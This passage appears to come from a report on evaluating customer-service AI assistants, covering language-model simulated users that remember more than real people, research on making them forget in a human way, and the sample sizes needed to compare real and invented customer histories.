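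Simulated users have a similar weakness, since they may remember more than real users do. A simulated customer who never forgets an order number would make the assistant's work too easy. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave people and language models classic memory experiments and found that the models remembered more, even when told to imitate humans. Better prompts and a step that compresses earlier text made the models forget in a more human way, and preliminary results suggest that this made them better simulated users in an education task. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) finds that simulators with limited memory can match people's overall accuracy, but that repeated information and distracting material still affect them differently from people.

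Replaying recorded conversations avoids invented histories, but only for customers whose conversations the company may use. The company could also ask some customers for permission to test the assistant on their real accounts. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 55% and 63%, it would need about 590 real and 590 invented histories. A few dozen real accounts would be too few for that comparison, but reading them could reveal kinds of history the testers hadn't thought to write.
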